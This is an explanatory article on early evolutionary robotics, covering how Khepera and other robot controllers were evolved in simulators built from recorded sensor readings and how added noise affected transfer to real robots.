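# Noise and recorded sensor readings in early simulators for evolving robot controllers

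## Evolving robot controllers in simulation

Evolutionary robotics, which took shape in the early 1990s, produces robot control programs by artificial evolution instead of by an engineer's design. Researchers began with a population of random controllers, scored each one by how well it drove a robot, and made the next population from altered copies of the better ones. Scoring took most of the time, so many groups did it in simulation and put only the finished controller on the real robot. Controllers that drove well in simulation often drove worse on the real robot. To narrow that difference, researchers built their simulators from sensor readings recorded on the robot and added random noise. Their experiments gave partly conflicting results about how much noise was best.

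### The Khepera

Most of these experiments used the Khepera, a cylindrical robot 55 mm across and 30 mm high. Mondada, Franzi and Ienne built it at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne and presented it in *Mobile Robot Miniaturization* (1993). It weighs 70 g and rests on two wheels and two small Teflon balls. Each wheel has its own motor and can turn in either direction, so the robot steers by running one wheel faster than the other.

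The robot has eight infrared sensors around its body, six at the front and two at the back. Each has an emitter and a separate receiver. When the emitter is on, the receiver measures the infrared light that nearby objects reflect, and the reading rises as an object gets closer. The range is only about 4 to 5 cm. With the emitter off, the receiver measures the infrared light already in the room, so a robot can also use the sensors to move towards a lamp. The readings do not change in proportion to distance, and they depend on the object's surface and the lighting, so no single simple equation describes them.

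The robot suited evolutionary experiments because it was small enough for a whole experiment to fit on a table. A cable carried sensor readings to a workstation and wheel commands back. The robot was also tough enough to survive weeks of bad controllers driving it into walls.

### A genetic algorithm acting on network weights

The controller was nearly always a small neural network, a set of simple units that pass numbers to one another through weighted connections. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, used a very small one. Eight input units took the readings of the eight infrared sensors, and each connected directly to two output units, one per wheel. An output unit multiplies each reading by the weight of its connection, adds the products and a threshold value, and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. An output of 1 drives the wheel at full speed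 in one direction, 0 drives it at full speed in the other, and 0.5 stops it.

The weights determine how the robot behaves. For example, if the connection from a left front sensor to the right wheel has a negative weight, the right wheel slows down when a wall comes close on the left, and the robot turns right, away from the wall. Connections within the output layer also fed earlier outputs back into the network, so the same readings could lead to different movements depending on what the robot had just been doing.

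A genetic algorithm searches for good weights, so nobody has to know them beforehand. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996), Floreano and Mondada represented each controller as a string of 20 numbers: 16 weights from sensors to wheels, and four for the thresholds and the feedback connections. The run started with 80 strings of small random numbers. The workstation loaded each string into the network in turn, let the robot make 80 moves of about a third of a second each, and recorded a score.

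The algorithm then copied each string in proportion to its score. It paired the copies at random and, with a probability of 0.1, performed crossover, exchanging the parts of the two strings that lay beyond a randomly chosen point. Finally, it mutated the strings. Each number had a probability of 0.2 of changing by a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5, so an average of four numbers changed per string. The 80 new strings replaced the old ones and the cycle began again. No weight changed while a controller was driving, so all improvement came from selection between generations.

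### The fitness function

Fitness is the score by which evolution selects controllers. For straight driving without collisions, Floreano and Mondada computed at every time step

F = V(1 − √ΔV)(1 − I)

and averaged the result over the run. All three quantities lie between 0 and 1 and come from the robot's own wheels and sensors, so nobody has to watch it.

V is the average rotation speed of the two wheels, regardless of direction. ΔV is the difference between the wheel speeds, taking direction into account. It is 0 when both wheels turn at the same speed in the same direction and 1 when they turn at full speed in opposite directions. The factor (1 − √ΔV) therefore rewards straight motion, and the square root penalizes even slight curves, since a ΔV of only 0.01 lowers the score by a tenth. I is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, so (1 − I) rewards distance from walls. Because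 the factors are multiplied, a controller that does very badly on one cannot make up for it on the others.

Two invented runs, both with the wheels at nine tenths of full speed, show the effect.

| Run | V | ΔV | I | Product | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and nearly straight, a wall at some distance | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.86 × 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Spinning on the spot, no wall in range | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.05 × 1 | 0.05 |

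Without the middle factor, the spinning robot would score higher, 0.90 to 0.81. Floreano and Mondada noted the same weakness in a second experiment, where they had deliberately dropped the straightness factor. A robot could score reasonably well by spinning far from the walls. Selection raises the score, whatever behaviour produces it. In a simulator, the score also depends on any errors in the simulated world. A strategy that scores well only because of such an error is an exploit, and it stops working when the controller runs on the real robot.

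### Evolution on the robot, and what it cost

Floreano and Mondada avoided that danger by not using a simulator. Their Khepera drove in a ring-shaped corridor with sharp corners, about 80 by 50 cm on the outside and only 8 to 12 cm wide. Between controllers, the workstation ran the wheels at random speeds for five seconds so that no controller started where the previous one had stopped. After about 50 generations, the best controllers were driving smooth laps without touching the walls.

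The evolved controllers had also adapted to details of the hardware that the fitness formula does not include. F is the same for forward and backward driving, yet the population soon settled on driving with the six-sensor side in front. Robots that drove the other way, with only two sensors in front, tended to get stuck in corners and soon disappeared from the population. The best controllers cruised at about three quarters of full speed, which depended on how the sensors responded and how often the network updated. This close fit is an advantage when controllers evolve on the real robot, but evolution in a simulator fits them just as closely to the simulated sensors.

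Evolution on the physical robot was slow. Each controller ran for about 26 seconds, plus the five seconds of random driving, so a generation of 80 took roughly 40 minutes and a hundred generations took well over 60 hours. The second experiment, in which the robot had to return to a charging area, ran for ten days, even with a simulated battery that lasted 20 seconds and recharged instantly. Floreano and Mondada estimated that it would have taken about six years with the robot's real battery.

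Simulation promised to reduce the time needed to evolve controllers. In one setup, 300 simulated generations took about one hour. In these experiments, a trial tests a controller once from one starting position, and an evaluation averages one or more trials into a fitness score. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) describes an obstacle-avoidance run of a thousand evaluations, each consisting of two trials of 20 simulated seconds, that finished in about 40 minutes on a workstation. The same trials would have taken about eleven hours on a robot. Population sizes and trial lengths differed between laboratories, so none of these figures gives an exact speedup, but simulation clearly saved a lot of time.

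Floreano and Mondada doubted that a simulation good enough to trust was worth having, because it might occupy specialist programmers for many months and cost more than a robot. In a later paper, they add that a simulator can hardly capture wear, friction, changing light and "non-white noise at all levels". Adding a fresh random number to every reading produces white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next, whereas real disturbances can persist from one reading to another.

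### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and on the real robot. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the best-known early warning of it in *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992). He thought it "a near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones, because real sensing and movement are so hard to simulate.

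Brooks complained, in a passage that Jakobi and colleagues quote, that a sensor at best delivers a fuzzy approximation of what it is apparently measuring and often returns something completely different. A programmer can imitate the fuzziness by adding random numbers to the simulated readings, but this does not correct a simulated sensor that is consistently wrong. Jakobi and colleagues suspected that Brooks was drawing on experience with rather different machines, and they considered the Khepera far easier to simulate accurately than many other robots.

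Evidence from the Khepera itself came in 1993 and was milder than the warning. Mondada and Verschure used a learning algorithm, rather than evolution, to adjust a single network controller as it ran, both in simulation and on the robot. Jakobi and colleagues reported that the behaviours were similar in kind, but that behaviour on the real robot was much less robust and the network needed far more learning steps to reach a reasonable standard. They thought this was partly because the simulation contained no noise. They offered this explanation after the fact, and a comparison between one noise-free simulator and one robot cannot separate the effect of the missing noise from the effects of the simulator's other inaccuracies.

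### The Sussex recommendations

Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, at the University of Sussex, took the warning about simulation seriously but still chose to simulate, because evolution on real robots seemed too slow. In *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* (1992), they called simulation a sensible strategy for the short to medium term. They strongly doubted it would work beyond that, since simulating a robot with even moderately good vision was painfully slow on the computers of the day. They advised researchers to base simulated sensors and motors on carefully collected measurements, to test evolved controllers regularly on the real robot, and to fix any serious discrepancy. They also recommended varying the simulated surroundings, so that controllers did not come to depend on one tidy environment, and "above all" taking noise into account at all levels.

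Noise in this sense is random variation in the simulated world around a controller whose weights stay fixed. A sensor reading comes out a little high, a wheel turns a little slowly, or a trial starts from a different spot. Mutation is also random, but it changes the controller itself, once, when the algorithm makes a new string from an old one, and the offspring inherit the change. Noise is not inherited. It affects the next generation through the score, because a controller that depends on exact readings does well in one trial and badly in another, which lowers its average and makes it less likely to be selected.

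The Sussex group also put noise inside the network. Harvey and colleagues thought this noise was valuable because it blurred the differences in score between similar controllers and so made the search less rugged. *Incremental Evolution of Neural Network Architectures for Adaptive Behaviour*, by Cliff, Harvey and Husbands, lists resilience to internal and external noise among the reasons for their choice of network. The group planned to use that resilience to help cross the reality gap. Harvey and colleagues argued that if the controller tolerates noise, the simulator need not be perfectly accurate, because moderate discrepancies between simulation and reality "can be treated as noise".

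In papers from 1992 and 1993, the group went a step further and added extra noise. Jakobi and colleagues restate the idea that noise beyond the level measured on the robot may help by blurring the simulator's inevitable errors. They called this extra noise an envelope of noise. A controller that can handle more uncertainty than the simulator's model contains may also handle the move to the real robot.

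Suppose that at a certain distance from a wall the simulated sensor reads 500 on average and the real one 540, and that the simulator uses the measured noise, which has a standard deviation of 10. A controller that turns when the reading passes 530 will turn at that distance about once in 700 readings in simulation, but five times out of six on the robot. Evolution in simulation therefore barely tests whether turning there is harmful. If the simulated noise has a standard deviation of 40 instead, the reading passes 530 nearly a quarter of the time, and a controller for which the turn is disastrous loses fitness in simulation.

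The example also shows a weakness of treating errors as noise. The real sensor reads 40 too high every time, whereas simulated noise makes readings too high at one step and too low at the next. A controller that averages over several steps can cancel the noise while remaining just as sensitive to the error. The recommendations are also in tension, because careful measurement gives a definite figure for how noisy the simulator should be, but the envelope is meant to exceed that figure, with no rule for how far. In 1995 Jakobi and colleagues tested this on the Khepera, with noise at zero, the measured level and double that level.

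## Two early tests of mismatched noise: a simulated aircraft and a Lego robot

Five years before the Sussex test, Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz of the US Naval Research Laboratory evolved rules for steering a simulated aircraft away from a missile. In *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition* (1990), they compared rules that learned with one level of sensor noise and were then tested with another. They concluded that too much noise in training is safer than too little, and later authors repeated this as advice for robot simulators. The tests of the finished rules were also simulated, but a 1995 study of a small Lego robot compared a simulator with a real machine.

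### Evading a simulated missile

The aircraft and the missile move in a two-dimensional world. The missile starts out faster and steers towards the plane's anticipated position, but it loses speed as it manoeuvres and eventually falls. The plane can turn more tightly, so it can escape with a well-timed series of turns. An escape scores 1000. If the missile hits, the score is ten times the number of seconds since detection, so it ranges from 10 to 200.

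The controller received six readings: the plane's own turning rate, the time since detection, and the missile's distance, bearing, heading and speed. All of them came in coarse steps, such as 100 units for distance and 10 degrees for heading. More than 25 million combinations of readings were still possible, so a useful rule had to cover many situations. At each time step the controller chose one of nine turning rates.

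The learning program, SAMUEL, used a genetic algorithm, but its controllers were sets of up to 32 if-then rules instead of neural networks. Each rule gave a range for each of several readings, and a turning rate to use when the readings fell within those ranges. It also had a strength, a running estimate of the score that followed when the rule was used, lowered if that score varied a lot. At each step, SAMUEL found the rules whose conditions matched the most readings. It then chose at random among those rules' turning rates, with better odds for rates that belonged to strong rules.

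The population held 100 rule sets, and selection acted on whole sets. Each set ran 20 trials from randomly chosen starting conditions, and its fitness depended on its average score. Crossover exchanged complete rules between two sets and was designed to keep together rules that had worked in sequence during a successful escape. Mutation changed a range or a turning rate within a single rule.

Every ten generations, the researchers ran the current best rule set for 100 trials in a "target environment", another version of the same simulator that stood in for the real world. Because both environments were simulated, the researchers could make the training and target environments differ in only one respect, which is impossible with a real robot. They ran each experiment for 200 generations and averaged the results of 20 independent runs.

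### Training with and without sensor noise

Grefenstette and colleagues prepared one environment with exact sensors and one with noisy sensors. In the noisy one, they added normally distributed noise to the readings of the missile's distance, bearing, heading and speed, and then rounded each result to the sensor's usual step. The noise had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10% of the sensor's full range.

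For heading, 10% of the range is 36 degrees. In their example, the missile's true heading is 66 degrees and the random number is 22, so the sum is 88 and the controller receives 90. This noise is large compared with the sensor's 10-degree steps, so only about one heading reading in nine would land on the correct step.

They trained rule sets in each environment, tested them in both, and presented the success rates as learning curves. Rule sets trained with exact sensors did "quite poorly" when the sensors became noisy, but those trained with noisy sensors did not do significantly worse when the noise was removed.

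This may be because each rule applies only to a range of sensor readings. Suppose a rule applies when the heading reading is between 60 and 80 degrees. With exact sensors, it applies whenever the true heading is 66. With the noise described above, it applies only about one time in three at that heading, and otherwise a different rule may turn the plane the wrong way. Training without noise does not select against such narrow ranges, while training with noise favours wider ranges, or neighbouring rules that propose similar turns, which still work when the readings are exact.

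A parallel experiment varied the starting conditions instead of the sensors. The simulator drew this between-trial noise once per trial, whereas the within-trial sensor noise changed from step to step. In the fixed version, the missile could come from any direction but always started 1000 units away, at a speed of 700, aimed straight at the plane. In the variable version, its distance and speed differed from those values by up to 20%, and its heading by up to 72 degrees.

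Rule sets trained on fixed starts did well from those starts and much worse from variable ones. As the variation widened gradually over 21 test environments, their performance fell steadily. Grefenstette and colleagues suggested that an exploit such as waiting three steps and then turning hard right might be responsible. This can work if the missile always starts at the same speed, but it fails if the speed changes.

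Rule sets trained on variable starts did well across the whole range of tests, but they learned more slowly than rule sets trained only on fixed starts and were slightly less effective when tested from those starts.

### The advice to err towards too much noise

Grefenstette and colleagues concluded that learning works best when the training simulator matches the target environment in both noise and starting conditions. They also concluded that if a perfect match is impossible, "it is better to have too little regularity" in training than to have regularities that the target lacks. Noise reduces regularity, so this favours too much noise over too little. *Simulation-Assisted Learning by Competition* (Ramsey, Grefenstette and Schultz, 1990), a separate conference paper, is devoted to differences in noise between the simulator and the target environment.

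The experiment supports this advice only within narrow limits, because the sensors had either no noise or 10% noise. "Too little" meant training with no noise for a world with 10%, and "too much" meant training with 10% for a world with none. The experiment did not test rules trained with 5% or 20% noise in a world with 10%. The results therefore show that 10% noise was safer than none, but not how far noise can exceed the correct level before it does harm.

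The reported comparison also provides little evidence of how much training with excess noise reduces performance. Each graph shows one group of trained rule sets in two test environments, and the significance tests compare those two curves. For the noise-trained rule sets, the test therefore shows that removing the noise did not hurt them. Measuring what they lost by training with unnecessary noise requires comparing them with rule sets trained on exact sensors, with both groups tested on exact sensors. On that point, the paper reports only its general finding that matched training was best.

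A further limit is that the target was itself a simulation. In *Learning Action Models as Reactive Behaviors* (1993), Schultz and Grefenstette acknowledged that the earlier work had used two simulations which differed only in the features under study. By then they were preparing to test SAMUEL on real robots, using the Nomad 200, a wheeled research robot with sonar, infrared and touch sensors. They noted that their simulator modelled communication and processing delays poorly, left out some kinds of noise, and did not reproduce the full non-linear response of the robot's sensors.

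The missile experiment contained no errors of that sort. Its noise had a mean of zero, so the sensors were right on average, and both environments obeyed the same laws of motion. The advice resembles the Sussex group's envelope of noise, but that envelope is meant to cover errors in the simulator itself, and the experiment did not test whether extra noise can do that. SAMUEL later evolved navigation rules in simulation that worked well on a real robot, a Nomad 200, according to the survey *Evolutionary Robotics* (Meyer, Husbands and Harvey, 1998). A successful transfer from one simulator does not show how much the noise contributed.

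Later summaries stated the advice more broadly than the data allowed. In 1992, Schultz and Grefenstette still wrote cautiously in *Using a Genetic Algorithm to Learn Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicles* that learned behaviour "might be applicable to the real world" if the simulation had more noise and more varied conditions than reality. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, presented the advice to robot builders as an established result. She recommended matching the noise if possible and otherwise using too much rather than too little, because learning algorithms may exploit spurious regularities. She cited the naval work together with the Sussex experiments, although the Sussex group had found that doubled noise also hurt transfer.

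### A wandering Lego robot

Miglino, Nafasi and Taylor evolved controllers for a small Lego robot and compared their scores in simulation with their scores on the physical robot. The robot carried a Motorola 6811 microprocessor and wandered over a white area with a black border. The simulator represented this area as a grid of 26 by 26 squares, and the robot's task was to touch as many squares as possible in a fixed time.

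The robot had two light sensors, one for the floor ahead and one for the floor behind, and each could only distinguish black from white. The controller was a neural network with two input units, two hidden units, two output units and one memory unit, which fed earlier activity back into the network. The two outputs selected one of four actions. A string of 17 whole numbers specified the network, and the genetic algorithm evolved 100 such strings for 600 generations. Scores rose in sharp steps separated by long flat stretches, and the steps corresponded to more complex behaviour.

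The researchers then transferred three of the evolved controllers to the Lego robot. The real robot did not follow the simulated paths, but its scores correlated with the simulated ones at 0.73. Adding random noise to the simulation raised the correlation to 0.79. In some cases the real robot scored higher than the simulated one.

Noise may have helped by keeping controllers from getting stuck in loops. On an exact grid without noise, a controller that starts from the same square always takes the same path, and it can end up circling the same few squares until time runs out. On a real floor, small errors in turning and driving would soon knock the robot out of the loop and onto new squares. Random noise in the simulator can do the same, which would bring the simulated score closer to the real one. Loops in the noiseless simulator would also explain how a real robot could outperform a simulated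 one.

The improvement was small. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line relation with the simulated scores accounted for about 53% of the variation in the real scores when the simulation had no noise, and 62% when it did. With only three controllers, that difference is weak evidence for any general rule. The comparison was also only between a simulation with noise and one without, so it does not show how much noise is best.

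In the missile experiment, Grefenstette and colleagues measured how well controllers performed after training with different noise, whereas the correlation for the Lego robot measures how well the simulator predicted real scores. A simulator could predict scores accurately and still produce poor controllers, if it correctly predicted that all of them would do badly.

### Matching scores and matching paths

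Miglino, Nafasi and Taylor concluded that the simulated and real robots behaved much alike. Meyer and colleagues also judge that the controllers worked well in the real world, but add that the real trajectories were "significantly different from the simulated ones". Authors can therefore cite this experiment as a successful transfer if they compare scores, or as an example of the reality gap if they compare paths.

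The real and simulated paths differed more than their scores did because many different paths touch the same number of squares. Suppose the real robot finishes one turn 5 degrees away from its simulated direction. After driving 20 squares, it is almost two squares off the simulated line. It then reaches the black border at a different place and turns there, and its path after that may have little in common with the simulated one. If it keeps reaching new squares at the same rate, its score hardly changes.

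Scores in simulation and on the robot can correlate highly without being equal. If three controllers scored 100, 200 and 300 in simulation and 50, 100 and 150 on the robot, the correlation would be a perfect 1, although every controller had lost half its score. Correlation measures whether the simulator ranks and spaces the controllers correctly, which helps in deciding which of them to try on the robot, but it does not measure how much performance they lose in the transfer.

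A robot's score can also differ between simulation and reality even when its path looks the same. Floreano and Mondada's fitness formula for the Khepera lowers the score whenever a sensor detects a nearby wall. A real robot that drove the same laps as the simulated one, but a centimetre closer to the wall, would look successful to an observer but score lower.

The right comparison depends on the task. If a robot only has to cover ground, the number of squares it covers is a sensible test and its exact route is unimportant. If it has to return to a charging area, an error in its path can make it fail completely.

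The noise level that appears best can also depend on the measure used. Noise in the simulator makes a controller take a different path in every trial. The average score over those trials may predict the real robot's average well even if no simulated path resembles any path the robot takes, so the noise level that best predicts scores may reproduce the robot's movements poorly.

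## Simulators built from recorded Khepera readings

A map of the floor was nearly enough to simulate the Lego robot's black-and-white sensors, but the Khepera's infrared readings vary with distance, angle, surface and light. Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi (1994) gave their simulator a sampled sensor model, which is a look-up table of readings recorded from a real Khepera. They did not try to derive the readings from the physics of reflected light.

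### Recording the sensors and wheels

The researchers placed the robot in front of a wall and let it turn on the spot while they recorded all eight infrared sensors. They took readings at 180 orientations, one every 2 degrees, and repeated the turn at 20 distances from the wall, for a total of 28,800 values.

The simulator can look up a reading by distance and orientation alone because a long, straight, evenly coloured wall looks the same from any point along it. A robot facing the north wall of an arena from 3 cm away should get the same eight readings as one facing the east wall from that distance. Recordings from a single stretch of wall can therefore serve for the whole arena, except in the corners, where two walls are in range.

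*Evolutionary Robotics: A Short Tutorial* (Floreano, 2005) gives a small example of such a table. The sensor value is 0.98 when an object is straight ahead at 1 mm, 0.96 when it is 2 degrees to the side at the same distance, and 0.95 when it is straight ahead at 2 mm. The simulator reproduces these numbers without a formula for how light reflects off the object.

Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi recorded the wheels in a similar way. Each motor had 20 possible states, giving 400 combinations. They measured how the robot moved for some of these and filled in the rest by symmetry. For example, if the robot curves left when the right wheel runs faster, swapping the two speeds should produce the mirror image. Mirroring alone would reduce the 400 combinations to 210, made up of the 20 in which both wheels run at the same speed and half of the other 380.

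Measuring half of the table and mirroring it to fill in the rest saves work but assumes that the two motors are identical. If the real robot always pulls slightly to the left, the measured half contains that pull, but the mirrored half contains a pull to the right, which the real robot never shows.

### One simulated time step

The simulator stores the robot's position and heading as exact numbers. At each time step, it calculates the wall's distance and direction and finds the table entry recorded nearest to those values. It adds random noise to the eight stored readings and passes them to the neural network, whose two outputs select a state for each motor. The motor table gives how far the real robot moved and turned in those states, and the simulator uses this to calculate the new position and heading.

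In an invented example of one pass through this cycle, the robot is 30 mm from a wall that lies 40 degrees to the left of its heading. In the table, a left front sensor reads 0.30 at that distance and angle, and the noise raises this to 0.32. The network takes the eight noisy readings and outputs 0.84 for the left wheel and 0.63 for the right. If the motor states are numbered from 0 to 19, these outputs correspond to states 16 and 12. According to the motor table, the real robot moved 4.5 mm and turned 4 degrees to the right in those states. The simulated robot is now between 26 and 27 mm from the wall, which lies 44 degrees to its left, so the next step starts with a different entry in the sensor table.

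Floreano lists the wheel speeds, the robot's coordinates and the sensor values as places to add noise in this cycle, and gives about 5% of the signal as a typical amount. The place matters because movement errors accumulate. If each step adds an independent random error of 1 degree to the heading, the typical error after 100 steps is 10 degrees. A sensor error lasts for one time step and affects later steps only through the movement it caused. Adding noise only to the sensors therefore tests a controller against misreadings, but not against gradual drift from its intended path.

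### Transfer, and further evolution on the robot

Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi evolved a network with eight inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. If each layer is fully connected to the next, the network has 20 weights, plus a threshold for each of the four hidden and output units. The researchers evolved a population of 100 controllers for 300 generations in the simulated arena and repeated the run three times.

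Fitness fell when Nolfi and his colleagues moved the controllers to the real Khepera, even though the simulator had added noise to the sensor readings. Jakobi and colleagues wrote of this result that the behaviours "did not transfer at all well". Nolfi and his colleagues then continued evolution on the real robot, and fitness recovered within 30 generations.

Continuing on the robot took far less time than evolving there from the start. If each evaluation took about 31 seconds, as in Floreano and Mondada's corridor experiment, the 3,000 evaluations in 30 generations of 100 controllers would have taken 26 hours, while the 300 simulated generations would have taken nearly 11 days on the robot. Lund and Miglino (1996), in *From simulated to real robots*, also reported that doing the main part of evolution in a simulator reduced the time dramatically.

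Recovery may be quick because the population needs only an adjustment. A controller that has learned in simulation to slow the right wheel when a wall is close on the left already has the right kind of connections. If the real sensor reads slightly higher than the simulated one, the robot turns too early, and a mutation to one weight or threshold may correct this. Jakobi and colleagues thought the quick recovery was probably due to the recorded sensor readings, which had brought the simulated controllers close to ones that worked.

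However, the recovery alone is weak evidence that the simulator helped. Floreano and Mondada's robot started from random weights and drove smooth laps after about 50 generations of 80 controllers, or 4,000 evaluations. Nolfi and his colleagues needed 3,000 evaluations on the real robot after 300 simulated generations, which is not many fewer. The networks and arenas differed, so comparing the two numbers is not a fair measure of how many evaluations the simulator saved. A direct test would run a random population and the population from the simulator on the same robot in the same arena, and compare them after 30 generations.

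Further evolution on the real robot also makes it harder to judge the effect of the simulator's noise. After 30 generations, controllers may perform equally well whatever noise the simulator used. The drop in fitness at transfer is the better measure, and in 1994 fitness clearly dropped despite the noise.

This remedy is also less practical when the robot cannot score itself. It can score straight driving, but if the score depends on something it cannot sense, a person or a camera has to measure it for every controller. Meeden thought combining simulated and physical evolution might be the best compromise between speed and accuracy, but she pointed out that it reduces the mismatch between simulator and robot without removing it.

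### Conservative noise

Miglino, Lund and Nolfi (1995), in *Evolving mobile robots in simulated and real environments*, evolved controllers for a simulated Khepera and transferred them to the real one. They claimed that recording the world through the robot's own sensors and motors can produce an accurate simulator. They also claimed that a "conservative" form of noise may significantly reduce the loss of performance at transfer, and that if some loss remains, a few more generations of evolution on the real robot are enough to produce successful and robust controllers.

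The finding about further evolution confirms what the 1994 experiment found. The claim about noise goes beyond that experiment, because the 1994 simulator already had sensor noise and its controllers still lost fitness. Miglino and colleagues attributed the improvement to a particular form of noise, whereas the Lego robot experiment only compared noise with no noise.

The abstract puts the word "conservative" in quotation marks but doesn't define it or give a figure for the reduction. A conservative estimate of noise could be a low one that avoids exaggeration or a high one that allows a margin of safety, and the word might refer to something other than the amount. The 1995 claim supports the idea that the kind of noise matters, but the abstract alone gives no noise level that another laboratory could copy.

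According to Meyer and colleagues, the controllers were neural networks with no hidden units or feedback connections, so the sensors acted directly on the wheels. Evolution set the weights and thresholds, and the fitness function had the same three components as Floreano and Mondada's.

A network like this keeps no trace of earlier readings, so it cannot average them over time. If noise pushes a reading up for one time step, the wheels respond at once. A network with feedback can smooth out such disturbances, so the same amount of simulated noise may affect it differently. This is one reason to be careful when comparing noise levels in the Italian experiments with those in experiments that used more complex networks.

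### Recorded readings compared with a formula

Floreano's tutorial gives a more specific account of the 1995 results, comparing two ways of simulating sensors for obstacle avoidance. In one, a formula calculates each reading and the simulator adds uniform noise. With 5% noise, for example, a reading of 500 is equally likely to become any value from 475 to 525. In the other, the readings come from a recorded table, again with 5% noise. Floreano cites Miglino and colleagues for the finding that the formula did not guarantee perfect transfer, while the table gave excellent transfer.

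He attributes the formula's weakness to non-uniform noise in the real environment. He might mean that small errors are more common than large ones, or that some places and some sensors are noisier than others. Both are plausible, but neither explains the whole result, because the simulator with the table also used 5% noise. The most obvious difference between the two simulators is their average readings. The table's averages came from the robot, whereas those from a simple formula could be consistently too high or too low.

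On this interpretation, the recorded data mattered more than the noise. A simulator whose average readings are nearly right needs noise mainly to imitate the variation in real readings, while one with larger errors in its averages would also need noise to hide those errors. The comparison cannot test this, because it did not vary the noise while keeping the table the same.

Expressing noise as a percentage of the signal can also make weak readings too consistent in the simulator. Noise of 5% is 50 units at a reading of 1,000, very close to a wall, but only one unit at a reading of 20, near the limit of the sensor's range. If the real sensor fluctuates by ten units even when nothing is near, controllers can evolve to rely on faint signals from distant walls that the real robot cannot detect. A table of recorded readings does not prevent this unless the researchers also record how much each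 reading varies.

### The Sussex criticism

To explain the poor transfer in 1994, Jakobi and colleagues suggested that Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi had sampled too coarsely and had possibly taken too few readings at each point to measure how the sensors varied. Jakobi's group preferred to fit a continuous mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings to large amounts of measured data, an approach they thought their own results supported better.

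The coarse spacing of the recorded distances could matter. If the researchers spread the 20 distances evenly over the sensors' range of about 5 cm, neighbouring ones were 2.5 mm apart. The sensor values in Floreano's plots run up to about 1,000, so the reading from a sensor facing the wall would change by about 50 units on average between neighbouring distances, and by much more where the response is steep.

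A simulator that uses the nearest recorded entry returns the same average reading until the robot is halfway to the next recorded distance, where the reading jumps. The real sensor has no such jump, but a controller could evolve to exploit it to detect an exact distance from the wall. Noise larger than the jump hides it. Lund and Miglino dealt with the gaps more directly, by interpolating between recorded values for positions they had not sampled.

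Taking too few readings per point causes a different error. Suppose a sensor's readings at one spot have a standard deviation of 10, and the researchers take a single reading that happens to be 15 too high. The simulator then treats that value as the average and adds noise around it, so the error remains for the whole evolutionary run. The average of ten readings would typically be off by only about 3, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. Researchers also need repeated readings to estimate the size of the noise, though an estimate from ten readings would still typically be off by about a quarter.

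In 1995, Miglino and colleagues concluded that sampling a robot's real sensor readings can produce an accurate model, and that changing the noise could significantly reduce the gap between simulated and real performance. If so, using tables of recorded readings was not itself the problem, and unsuitable noise may have caused at least part of the earlier loss in performance.

The Sussex criticism could also be right. Noise can blur the jumps in a coarse table, so better transfer with different noise does not show that the sampling was fine enough. Separating the two explanations would require testing tables of several resolutions, each with several kinds of noise. Anil Seth later used coarse tables with high noise, but for a different task and with different aims.

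### From walls to objects

A table recorded in front of a wall cannot supply the readings for a small cylinder, because a wall fills the view of several neighbouring sensors, while a cylinder may strongly affect only one or two. Researchers therefore have to record each kind of object separately, by turning the robot in front of it at a range of distances. A cylinder looks the same from all sides, so the robot's distance and orientation are again enough to look up the readings.

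In *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots* (1996), Nolfi extended the method to objects, using a Khepera with a gripper. The robot had to clear small cylinders out of a walled arena by finding a cylinder, picking it up, carrying it to the wall while avoiding any others, and releasing it outside. It had to tell cylinders from walls because it needed to approach cylinders but stay clear of walls until it was carrying something.

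According to Meyer and colleagues, Nolfi based fitness mainly on the number of objects the robot released outside the arena in a given time, with a small bonus for picking one up. Without the bonus, nearly all early controllers would have scored zero, leaving selection no basis for choosing among them. Nolfi also made the simulated robot meet other cylinders more often while it was carrying one. These encounters would otherwise have been rare, and there would have been little selection for avoiding a second object when the gripper was full.

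The best controllers had what Nolfi called an emergent modular architecture. He fixed the number of network modules and how they could compete, but did not assign tasks to the modules. Evolved weights determined which module controlled the robot at each moment. Nolfi evolved these controllers in simulation and later loaded them onto the real Khepera.

In a related experiment, a Khepera had to explore an arena, avoid the walls and stay near a cylinder once it found one. The walls and the cylinder were hard to tell apart from most positions. Meyer and colleagues report that the evolved controllers still worked on the real robot because they relied heavily on active perception, moving in ways that made the difference easier to detect.

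Tasks like these need more accurate recorded tables than obstacle avoidance does. To avoid obstacles, the robot can turn away from anything that raises a front sensor's reading, and a moderate error in the reading changes only when it turns. To distinguish a wall from a cylinder, it has to use differences between two sets of readings, and errors that are small compared with the readings may be large compared with those differences. Similarly, noise that hardly affects obstacle avoidance could make a wall and a cylinder impossible to distinguish in a single time step.

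### Several objects, other surfaces and changing light

The number of recordings grows quickly once more than one object can be in range. A single object at 180 orientations and 20 distances requires 3,600 positions, which the robot could record in an hour at one per second. Two objects can each be at any of those positions, which makes nearly 13 million combinations, including some in which the objects would overlap. Recording that many would take about 150 days without a break.

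Researchers can avoid this by recording objects one at a time and combining the readings, for instance by adding them together or using only the nearest object's. The combined values are then calculated rather than recorded, and an error in the combining rule would appear wherever two objects are close together, including every corner of an empty arena, where two walls meet. Floreano therefore considered sampling feasible only for simple sensors and simple environments, with square and circular objects.

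A table is also valid only for the surface the researchers recorded. Dark walls generally reflect less infrared light than white ones, so a nearby dark wall can produce the same reading as a white wall further away. In one of Nolfi and Parisi's experiments, which Meyer and colleagues summarize, the walls could be either dark or white, and controllers had to detect which kind of arena they were in during their lifetime, which they did by adjusting their weights as they drove. They would not have needed this ability in a simulator with a table for white walls alone.

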